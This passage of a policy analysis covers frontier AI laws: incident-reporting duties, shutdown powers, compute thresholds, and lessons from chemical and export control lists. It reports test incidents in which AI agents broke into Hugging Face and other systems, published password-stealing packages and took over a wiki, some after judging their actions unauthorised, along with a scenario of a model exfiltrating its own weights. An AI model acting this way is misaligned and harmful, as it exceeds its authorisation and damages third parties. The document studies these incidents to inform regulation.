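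The bill excludes testing for good reason. Testers provoke models into resisting shutdown in simulations, and if every success counted as an incident, companies would have a motive to test less. Congress could avoid discouraging tests by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test. As written, the bill also treats similar conduct differently, because training does not clearly count as testing. The agents' unauthorised behaviour during training in May might count as an incident, while the break-in during the July test might not.

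According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, which would exclude OpenAI's main model because OpenAI had not offered it to anyone. The bill's text arguably covers more. It defines a covered system only by its computing cost, which must exceed $100 million, and applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI's public models would bring the company under the law, and its unreleased models might then be covered too if they cost enough. A laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt, however dangerous its research. The bill was still in committee in late November.

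Even a perfectly drafted shutdown power would have done little in July, because OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion until the 19th. The reporting deadline would have mattered more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took about 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. However, the bill's reports would go to Washington.

Shutting down a research model also takes nothing away from customers. After the breach, OpenAI locked away the main model's weights and delayed some training runs, and the only effect on users was a longer wait for the next models. Someone who opposes withdrawing released models because they have many uses can therefore accept strict rules on how developers run unreleased ones.

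### The European duty to report incidents

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning finished products, because legislators added the chapter on models late and did not adapt the definition.

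The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) criticises as vague, lists four outcomes. LawAI compares each with the Hugging Face breach.

- Death or serious harm to someone's health did not occur.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure did not occur either, since EU law doesn't currently treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.
- A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights would have to be serious, and nothing public suggests one.
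- Serious harm to property is the only plausible outcome, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

Read literally, the duty did not cover a break-in by 700 agents. The European Commission reads it more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. One of its examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. OpenAI has signed a voluntary code with similar wording. LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive because the duty exists to keep regulators informed. But that reading doesn't bind a court, and a company that doesn't want to report an incident can point to the definition.

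It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, since it generally applies to models on the EU market. Sol's part in the July breach brought that incident closer to the Act's scope. If OpenAI had been testing only its research model, it might have had no duty to report the breach.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. It hasn't said whether it reported the Australian breach. Fortune (2026) describes another case in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters had reported it. Legal uncertainty may explain some of this silence, and a clearer definition would fix that, but the company may also be reluctant to report. LawAI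 therefore also suggests protecting companies that report from sanctions, as aviation regulators do.

California's law on frontier models has a similar gap. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. LawAI proposes requiring a report whenever an agent escapes its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt, and extending the duty to all of a frontier developer's models.

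### The argument that catastrophe is a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these facts and still oppose building policy around a catastrophe caused by a model's own conduct. In "AI as Normal Technology" they call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system does enormous harm by acting against people's intentions, the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and more measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because everyone knows it can happen and no measurement will remove the uncertainty about whether it will.

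Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk from misalignment may be zero, because organisations give a machine more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less. A robot told to fetch paperclips quickly might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A model might behave well only until people trust it, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining the model's internals and using other AI to detect it.

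They prefer defences in the systems under attack, which work against both criminals and runaway agents. Restrictions on models are certain to have drawbacks and may have no benefit.

Several findings about the incidents support them. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the July attack rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". After the misbehaviour, OpenAI locked the main model away, much as the robot's owners would.

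The incidents are stronger evidence against the idea that a misbehaving machine gets stopped before its misbehaviour matters. An organisation can reject such a machine when deciding whether to adopt it, but these agents harmed strangers before that point, while their developers were still finding out what they could do. Some agents also recognised the problem and carried on. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three Claude models, realised that its target was real and continued its attack. OpenAI published the reasoning of agents that judged the attack on Hugging Face arguably unauthorised but went ahead.

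Downstream defences had a mixed record. Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents, and the software registry removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, and Services Australia seems to have learned of a June break-in only when it read OpenAI's email in September. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that this is why they want governments to pay for better defences, but it also shows that those defences are still far from able to replace rules on developers.

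The incidents therefore show that agents can exceed their limits and harm outsiders without anyone intending it. They are much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because the agents were seeking test answers and the damage was modest. But their narrow aims are only partly reassuring. An agent that will break into a company for test answers might break into a hospital's systems for the same reason, and patients could die. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably class that as an accident. Governments regulate to prevent accidents in ordinary industries before anything goes on sale, for example by inspecting chemical plants and laboratories that handle pathogens, so treating AI as a normal technology gives no reason to leave its testing unregulated.

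### Evidence that would settle the question

A record of safe runs can't show that the risk is zero. If none of *n* independent runs ends in a catastrophe, we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance per run is below about 3/*n*. For Anthropic's 141,006 runs, that ceiling is about 1 in 47,000. Even a billion runs without a catastrophe would be consistent with a rate of up to three per billion, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. The calculation is also too optimistic, because runs are not independent when agents cooperate, and because developers replace their models every few months, whereas astronomers could keep measuring the same asteroid.

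Finding out why the agents misbehaved would provide better evidence. OpenAI's investigation found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages during the July incident. Some agents had also learned in training that probing their surroundings earned rewards. If that is the whole cause, developers should be able to remove the behaviour by rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible. Testers could check by giving retrained models impossible tasks in a sealed environment with an apparent way out. The engineering view would be much stronger if the models stayed inside even with no sign that anyone was watching, and weaker if they only got better at hiding the behaviour. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, which is encouraging, but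 that was one run.

The Decoder reports that after the July attack, METR proposed questions for independent investigations, including whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The July investigation could not answer all of these because METR and Redwood looked almost entirely at records from one week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned fixes. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the investigators had only six days of supervised access. One of them, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Her colleagues' findings on deception are less alarming, and only investigators with longer and broader access could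 tell which reading is right. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, so a legislator who wants the answer has to require access before the next incident.

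## Technology neutrality and the frontier AI laws that depart from it

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should govern conduct and effects without singling out a technology. A fraud statute that covers lies told by letter, telephone or chatbot follows this principle. Legislators who want access to AI developers' records before an incident must define which developers the law covers, and most have used a threshold of computing operations, often combined with a sum of money. This departs from neutrality because a duty that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations covers one model and exempts another that may do the same things.

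### What people mean by neutrality

Technology neutrality first took hold in telecommunications, according to *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, where it meant roughly that the market should decide which technology wins. In *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, Almada calls it a popular slogan of European lawmakers, who have since invoked it in data protection and platform law.

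Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complains that advocates of technology neutrality use the term in different senses. Some want rival technologies to face the same rules. Others want the law to state a result and let companies choose how to achieve it, or want a statute general enough to still work in twenty years. A law can be neutral in one sense but not another. For example, a law that required only online lenders to explain every refusal would let them use any software to do so, but would also impose a burden that lenders with branches don't face.

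*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) treats technology neutrality mainly as advice on drafting. Legislators should write laws that are general enough to last as technology changes, but clear enough that people know what the laws require. One of Koops's test cases is the constitutional right to secret communications. The Dutch constitution protected letters, telephone calls and telegrams by name, so it was unclear whether email was protected until an amendment in 2022.

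Technology-neutral rules are also harder to evade. European law on genetically modified crops targets plants altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for splicing in chosen genetic material. According to Wang and colleagues, seed producers turned instead to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial traits, and their risks may be as great or greater.

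Critics of technology-neutral law usually complain that it is vague. A company required to achieve a result, rather than install a named component, may have to guess which technology will do it. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) warns that small companies find this hardest, and describes a partial remedy in which regulators give examples of acceptable technologies but leave the choice open. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, calls the principle "suboptimal and often self-defeating" and disputes that general wording makes a law last longer or treat old and new technologies equally. The New Mexico disclosure bill is an example of general wording that fits badly.

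Wang and colleagues point out in a footnote that some of the problems blamed on technology-specific law come from its use of precise numbers. Any bright line, such as a speed limit, covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. A law specific to language models could avoid a bright line by requiring only reasonably effective filters.

Koops proposes mixing abstract and concrete rules, spreading them over several levels of legislation and re-examining them periodically. The right mix depends partly on how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. The EU ended up with a similar approach to AI, though it started with a different one.

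### The EU AI Act, from purpose to computing power

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal classified an AI system by its intended purpose, the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Sorting job applications was a high-risk purpose, so a company selling software for it would have to manage risks, document its data and provide for human oversight. The proposal banned a few practices outright, required chatbots to disclose that they were machines, and imposed no new requirements on most other AI.

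The Commission wanted its definition of AI to be technology-neutral and future-proof. The scheme was largely neutral between AI techniques, because the same duties applied whatever type of model sorted job applications. But it treated software differently from people, since a human recruiter had none of these duties.

In a law like this, the stated purpose determines which tier applies and what the company must test, such as whether equally good applicants get equal scores. It also makes that company the responsible one. A general-purpose model has no such purpose. It appears on no list of high-risk uses, so the 2021 rules would have treated it much like ordinary software, even if thousands of employers sorted applications with it. Its developer would have no specific use to test, and the duties would fall on a small firm that builds the recruitment product and can't inspect the model's training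 data or change its weights. A developer could protect itself further by prohibiting use of the model for hiring in its terms.

National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, first tried to extend the original scheme. By late 2022 they had proposed applying versions of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems themselves, exempting developers whose instructions excluded every high-risk use. Engler criticized this plan, partly because he found it unclear how a company could sell a general-purpose model and still run a risk management system for it. He also thought that if the duty to hand over models covered every pre-trained model meant for high-risk use, legislators would not need to define general-purpose AI.

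OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act gave developers of "foundation models" their own duties. The final law, adopted in 2024, separates the model from the systems built on it. A recruitment product built on a general-purpose model keeps its intended purpose and its high-risk duties. The model itself falls under a separate chapter if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, however it reaches the market.

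Developers of such models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

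The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, without requiring anyone to identify the model's uses first. The developer must then notify the Commission, and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users, and it can change the threshold through secondary legislation. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the argument, much as the Commission's 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle let officials shift the burden of proof to businesses in individual cases.

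Critics still find the EU AI Act too tied to the technology of its day. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, argues that parts of the Act risk locking in particular technologies and business arrangements, because AI supply chains are already more complex than the Act assumes. Defossez and Napier, in *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, object that a fixed threshold encourages developers to work around it, and that fixed categories miss systems that become riskier after release. The power to designate models below the threshold is a good answer to developers who stop just short of it, provided that officials notice them.

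### Newsom's veto and the state laws that followed

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might become equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

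These objections call for different changes. A law should cover more models if small ones are dangerous, but it should regulate uses instead if basic functions are harmless. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, makes neither change. It keeps the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it requires much less than the bill he vetoed. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't bar customers from any use of a model, so a misplaced threshold matters much less.

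New York followed a similar path. The legislature's first version of the RAISE Act barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law drops the ban and closely resembles California's.

Illinois has a similar statute, SB 315. In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan (D-MA) and Jay Obernolte (R-CA) sponsor the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws whose transparency, audit or reporting duties the federal bill aims to displace.

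Utah's frontier AI bill, HB 286, failed although it mostly imposed disclosure duties. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed the bill, and a House committee passed it without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill also had a provision that depended on use, which would have required large developers to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably access.

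| Law or bill | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Assess the model before release, keep a means of shutting it down, withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and release reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force |
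| New York RAISE Act | The same figures as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties at $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety and child protection plans, report incidents within 15 days, let whistleblowers sue | Died in the state Senate |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Publish reports, then undergo audits, then retain a permanent verifier; the Commerce Secretary may issue emergency orders | In committee, with Trahan rewriting it |
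| Senate draft | The most advanced models, with no public figure | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks; the government may block a release | Negotiators had published no text by mid-September |

### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below. Any company that has trained a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company must also permanently retain a licensed verification organisation, with access to unredacted records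 at any time.

The sponsors released an earlier draft of the bill in June. It reserved its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By July the sponsors had moved partway towards the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar are leading talks on a Senate draft that would go further. Two aides described a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). A company could go to federal court to challenge an order blocking its model. The duty is about as technology-neutral as a rule on frontier models can be, and it has the weakness the 2015 paper describes, since nobody can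 yet list the measures that would satisfy it.

Neither proposal seems close to passing. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance a new version without Obernolte. She wants it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Under her revision, California could keep or strengthen SB 53 as long as it protected people at least as well as federal law.

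Other legislators want a trigger based on abilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include accelerating AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. These criteria are closer to the hazard than any count of operations, but they are harder to apply. Someone has to test for each ability, and a system can meet one of the criteria without being superintelligent by most people's standards, as OpenAI's agents did when they entered secured systems without authorisation in July.

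### What the thresholds measure

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough proxy for its capabilities, which are in turn a rough proxy for its hazards. Wang and colleagues mostly dislike such proxies, but they concede that officials can check the number, developers know before training whether the law will cover them, and regulators can act before anyone is hurt.

Compute thresholds are still only loosely linked to any particular hazard. Suppose two companies each spend 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations on a model, and one removes advanced virology from its training data. That company's model is probably less useful to someone growing a pathogen, yet both companies have the same duties. A third company might train a small model almost entirely on viral genomes and fall far below the threshold. That model would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of a foundation model,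 which must be trained on broad data and suit a wide range of tasks. Newsom worried about this case, and none of the thresholds in the table covers it. The EU's power to designate smaller models doesn't cover it either, because a model that can do only one thing is not general-purpose.

Revenue is less closely related to the hazard. It reflects how many people pay for a company's products and how easily the company can afford lawyers and auditors, which are sensible reasons to spare start-ups. But under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion over three years on a model used only by its own researchers would stay in the lowest tier if it had sold nothing, because the next tier requires revenue as well as spending. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. If it then sold $60 million worth of chatbot subscriptions, it would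 need both, even though the subscriptions would not make the research model more dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test has the same flaw.

Dropping the revenue test from the second tier would fix this at little cost to start-ups, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay for an audit.

### How the thresholds age

Computing thresholds go out of date as chips get cheaper, because more companies can cross them. If a chip performs 5×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (assumed figures), 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 56 million chip-hours and cost about $110 million. Chips that are four times as fast at the same price would cut the cost to less than $30 million, and a mid-sized company might then cross the threshold with a model well behind the best.

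Training methods also improve, so models need fewer operations to reach a given ability. Suppose a model needs 3×10<sup>26</sup> operations this year to give real help with a pathogen, and that this requirement falls threefold each year. A new model with the same ability would be exactly at the American threshold in a year and below the European one in a little over three years.

Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold, so that it doesn't burden harmless developers, while better methods are a reason to lower it, so that it doesn't miss dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would have an official in the Commerce Department review its thresholds at least every two years and set them to match the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but the official could only raise them. If the official found that smaller models had become dangerous, lowering the thresholds would require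 a new law from Congress. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

Lowering the computing threshold would bring in the small developers it was meant to spare. That is a reason to make the power to lower it hard to use, for instance by requiring evidence of a specific dangerous ability, but the bill's sponsors have left the power out. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* proposes adaptive rules with several triggers. The EU has a modest version, which presumes that models trained with enough computing power are covered and lets regulators designate others. The American laws and bills in the table could copy it without changing the duties they impose.

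### Disclosure, audits and the power to stop a model

The state frontier AI laws in force do not prohibit any use of a frontier model. They require large developers to document how they manage catastrophic risks, follow those procedures and tell the state when something goes wrong. The burden falls on perhaps a dozen companies and affects their customers only through prices and the timing of releases. Ball's objection to licensing hardly applies to these laws.

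Under disclosure rules, a company can publish a poor plan, follow it perfectly, and pass an audit that checks only whether it did so. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this at the top tier by having the verifier also judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill defines them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

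This test is unusual for a safety law because a model's breadth counts in its favour. In the earlier worked example, the model brought its users $500 million a year, against an expected loss of $100 million at the lowest probability of catastrophe, so it would pass with no safeguards. The $0.5 million safeguard would clearly be worth its cost, but the definition would give the verifier no basis for requiring it. An equally dangerous model with a tenth of the users would fail. The regulator could correct this by writing minimum requirements for assessments that have verifiers ask whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

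The bill's provision on dangerous help is better drafted. Information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook gives the same answer, but not by showing that a rival's model does. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June relied partly on such a comparison with a rival's model.

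The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if he finds in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He could issue a provisional order for 45 days based on a preliminary finding, or an order for 90 days at a time based on a full one. He would have to state what would end the order, and justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one. Because he could restrict a model without suspending it, he could order a developer to switch off one kind of assistance and leave the rest running.

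Secretary Lutnick sent his letter of 12 June without most of these protections. The bill probably would not have constrained him, though. It would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but he cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Commerce could argue that the bill left its export powers untouched. Congress would have to close that route in export-control law.

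The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For models with systemic risk, the Act also goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find. But it leaves the choice of means mostly to them, so a developer could comply by blocking every question about viruses or only the few dangerous ones. A voluntary code of practice gives developers guidance on what would satisfy the law, which is the remedy the 2015 paper suggests for vague standards.

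## Chemical schedules and export control lists as models for AI

Computing thresholds identify large models, but legislators worry about models that help with pathogens or hacking. Governments control dangerous chemicals and sensitive technology more directly. They publish control lists of items whose making, sale or export requires a licence or a report, and mostly leave other items alone. A list of dangerous AI abilities might let them regulate models in the same way.

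### How a control list works

A full entry on a control list, with the rules around it, has five parts.

- It names the item precisely enough for a customs officer or a laboratory to recognise it, often with a registry number.
- It may add a technical parameter, such as the speed of a chip or the length of an encryption key, so that ordinary versions escape.
- It usually sets a quantity or concentration below which nobody has to do anything.
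- It requires checks on the buyer and on the end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the item. The seller may need a signed declaration or a government licence.
- A catch-all clause covers unlisted items that the seller knows are going to a forbidden use. An exporter may need a licence for an ordinary pump if she knows the buyer wants it for a chemical weapons plant.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

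The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, starts with a catch-all definition of a chemical weapon. The definition, which NTI reprints, covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with the permitted purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the treaty's administrator, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains that the criterion applies to a chemical whether or not it is on any list.

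The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. They don't define chemical weapons, as the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* points out. The criteria for listing a chemical include how dangerous and how useful it is. Schedule 1 is for weapons and their close relatives that have little or no peaceful use. A country may make no more than one tonne of these a year and hold no more than one tonne at any time, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. Laboratories still use saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 toxin, to calibrate their tests for shellfish poisoning. Phosgene has been used as a battlefield weapon, but it is on Schedule 3, the least restrictive, because industry needs it in bulk to make plastics.

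By these criteria, a general-purpose model looks more like phosgene than saxitoxin. It is potentially dangerous and very widely used, which would favor declarations and inspections over a ceiling. But one of its abilities might have almost no peaceful use, and the schedules do not provide for a product that belongs on both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3.

### Thiodiglycol and chlorine

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of water-based inks, dyes and some resins, and also a precursor of mustard gas. It is on Schedule 2, the treaty's middle schedule. The rules for that schedule appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the table applies them to some invented businesses.

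| Situation | What the treaty's rules require |
|---|---|
| An ink maker uses 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year | No declaration |
| It uses 4 tonnes a year | Annual declarations of the amounts, the purposes and any exports |
| It uses 15 tonnes a year | The declarations, plus inspections at 48 hours' notice |
| It wants to sell thiodiglycol to a country outside the treaty | It may not |
| A print shop buys ink that is 5% thiodiglycol | No declaration |

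Declarations start above one tonne and inspections above ten. The print shop is exempt because the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits* (2000), a decision by the treaty's members, excludes mixtures containing 30% or less of a chemical in thiodiglycol's part of the schedule. The rules don't stop anyone from making or buying ink, but inspectors check the factory's records for signs of diversion and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals.

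Without such checks, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat was able to supply thiodiglycol to Saddam Hussein's Iraq between 1986 and 1988, before the treaty existed. Prosecutors said that he delivered more than 1,000 tons and that over 800 tons ended up on the battlefield, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). The Taipei Times (2005) reports that they also accused him of shipping it from Japan through several countries under labels such as "flame retardants", and that he told the court he thought the textile industry would use it. The court convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years, which an appeal court raised to 17, according to the International Crimes Database's *Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat. v. The Netherlands*.

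Traders can lie about their customers, but the treaty gives officials other evidence. For the first three years, before a member could send a Schedule 2 chemical to a country outside the treaty, that country's government had to certify the quantity, the end use, and the end user's name and address, and that nobody would pass the chemical on. Since then, members have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another. An official who knows roughly how much thiodiglycol a country's textile mills use can also tell when an order is too large, whatever its stated use.

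Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Because it is widely used in industry and attackers have used it as a weapon in recent years, the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives it as an example of an unscheduled chemical of security concern. Anyone who releases it to hurt people has used a chemical weapon because, as The Trench explains, the treaty prohibits purposes rather than the toxic chemical itself. But the treaty's declarations and routine inspections don't cover a plant that makes only chlorine. The prohibition makes an attack a crime but gives little warning of one, so each country has to decide whether to add security rules or reporting duties.

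A model's help with persuasive emails, like chlorine, is too common and useful to monitor item by item, so the law has to focus on what people do with it. Detailed help with making a pathogen spread more easily is closer to a Schedule 1 chemical.

The general purpose criterion also covers weapons that the schedules miss. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and one poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018. Using Novichok on a person was already illegal under the treaty, but members added these agents to Schedule 1 only in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. It was the first change to the schedules in the treaty's history, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Developers replace their frontier models every few months, so an AI list without a purpose clause would be out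 of date most of the time.

### Explosives precursors

The treaty mostly concerns factories and governments, while the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) is aimed at the shops where people who make bombs at home buy their chemicals. To decide how to treat each chemical, legislators considered how threatening it is, how much of it people trade, and whether limiting its concentration could make bomb-making significantly less likely while still allowing ordinary uses.

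Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide, a bleach and disinfectant, at concentrations up to 12%, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2018)209* (2019). Between 12% and 35%, a member of the public needs a licence, if the country offers one, and above 35% no licence is available. For four other chemicals, including potassium chlorate, legislators found no legitimate use by the public at higher strengths and abolished licences. A farmer or hairdresser who needs a stronger product for work can still buy it, but the seller must ask for a declaration of its end use.

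Sellers must also report suspicious transactions and significant thefts or disappearances within 24 hours. A transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to think the buyer intends to make explosives. This duty applies to listed chemicals at any concentration, but not to products from which the chemical would be extremely difficult to extract. Online marketplaces must also detect and report suspicious sales, but they don't have to check buyers' identities and have no general duty to monitor their users.

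There is little evidence that restricting public sales of explosives precursors works. When the EU replaced its rules in 2019, it acknowledged that the old ones had not adequately kept criminals from obtaining the chemicals. Member states also disagree about how strict to be. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) records that Belgium and France prohibit sales to the public above the lower concentration limit, while the Netherlands and Sweden license some of them. The Commission has been evaluating the regulation since 2025.

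Criminals can also change ingredients. The regulation lets the Commission add substances to the reporting list, urgently if necessary, and lets a country act against an unlisted chemical. Drug precursors raise the same problem, and a 2026 regulation put nine more under EU control. Eight of the nine are ingredients for just four synthetic stimulants, according to the EU's drugs agency (EUDA, 2026).

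### Export controls on technology

Export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge that could help a foreign military. More than 40 countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps one list of weapons and another of dual-use items. The arrangement isn't a treaty. Members agree on the lists by consensus, write them into their own law and decide for themselves which licences to grant. The dual-use list relies heavily on technical parameters. Its basic entry on encryption, for example, covers products that use a symmetric key longer than 56 bits.

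One change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list raised a problem similar to that of AI models that find software flaws. In 2013 members added tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defences. They were targeting companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. But security researchers use similar tools and send each other descriptions of flaws across borders, and their strong objections stopped a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2015 to implement the entry. The original entry failed because it described what the tools do, which is the same for defenders and attackers. In 2017 the members added exemptions based on purpose, covering people who are disclosing a flaw or responding to an attack.

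American law also counts some transfers within the country as exports. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country, usually the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The rule makes sense for engineers who study the drawings for a jet engine and could later build one in their own country. It fits chatbot users much less well, because they receive answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. The June 2026 order nevertheless required a licence before any foreign person inside or outside the United States could use two Claude models, as News Anyway (2026) reports.

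Commerce had earlier tried to control the weights themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued a rule that mainly concerned exports of AI chips but also created a new list entry for the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The entry exempted published weights. It also exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best published ones, since restricting them would have achieved little. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and insulted countries whose chip supply it would have limited.

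The entry was never tested in practice, so its withdrawal is little evidence of whether it would have worked. Its technical parameter was the amount of computing, which is only loosely linked to any particular hazard, and it controlled the whole model. But the rule restricted only transfers of the weights, so a foreign customer could still have asked a hosted model about anything.

### Encryption in the 1990s

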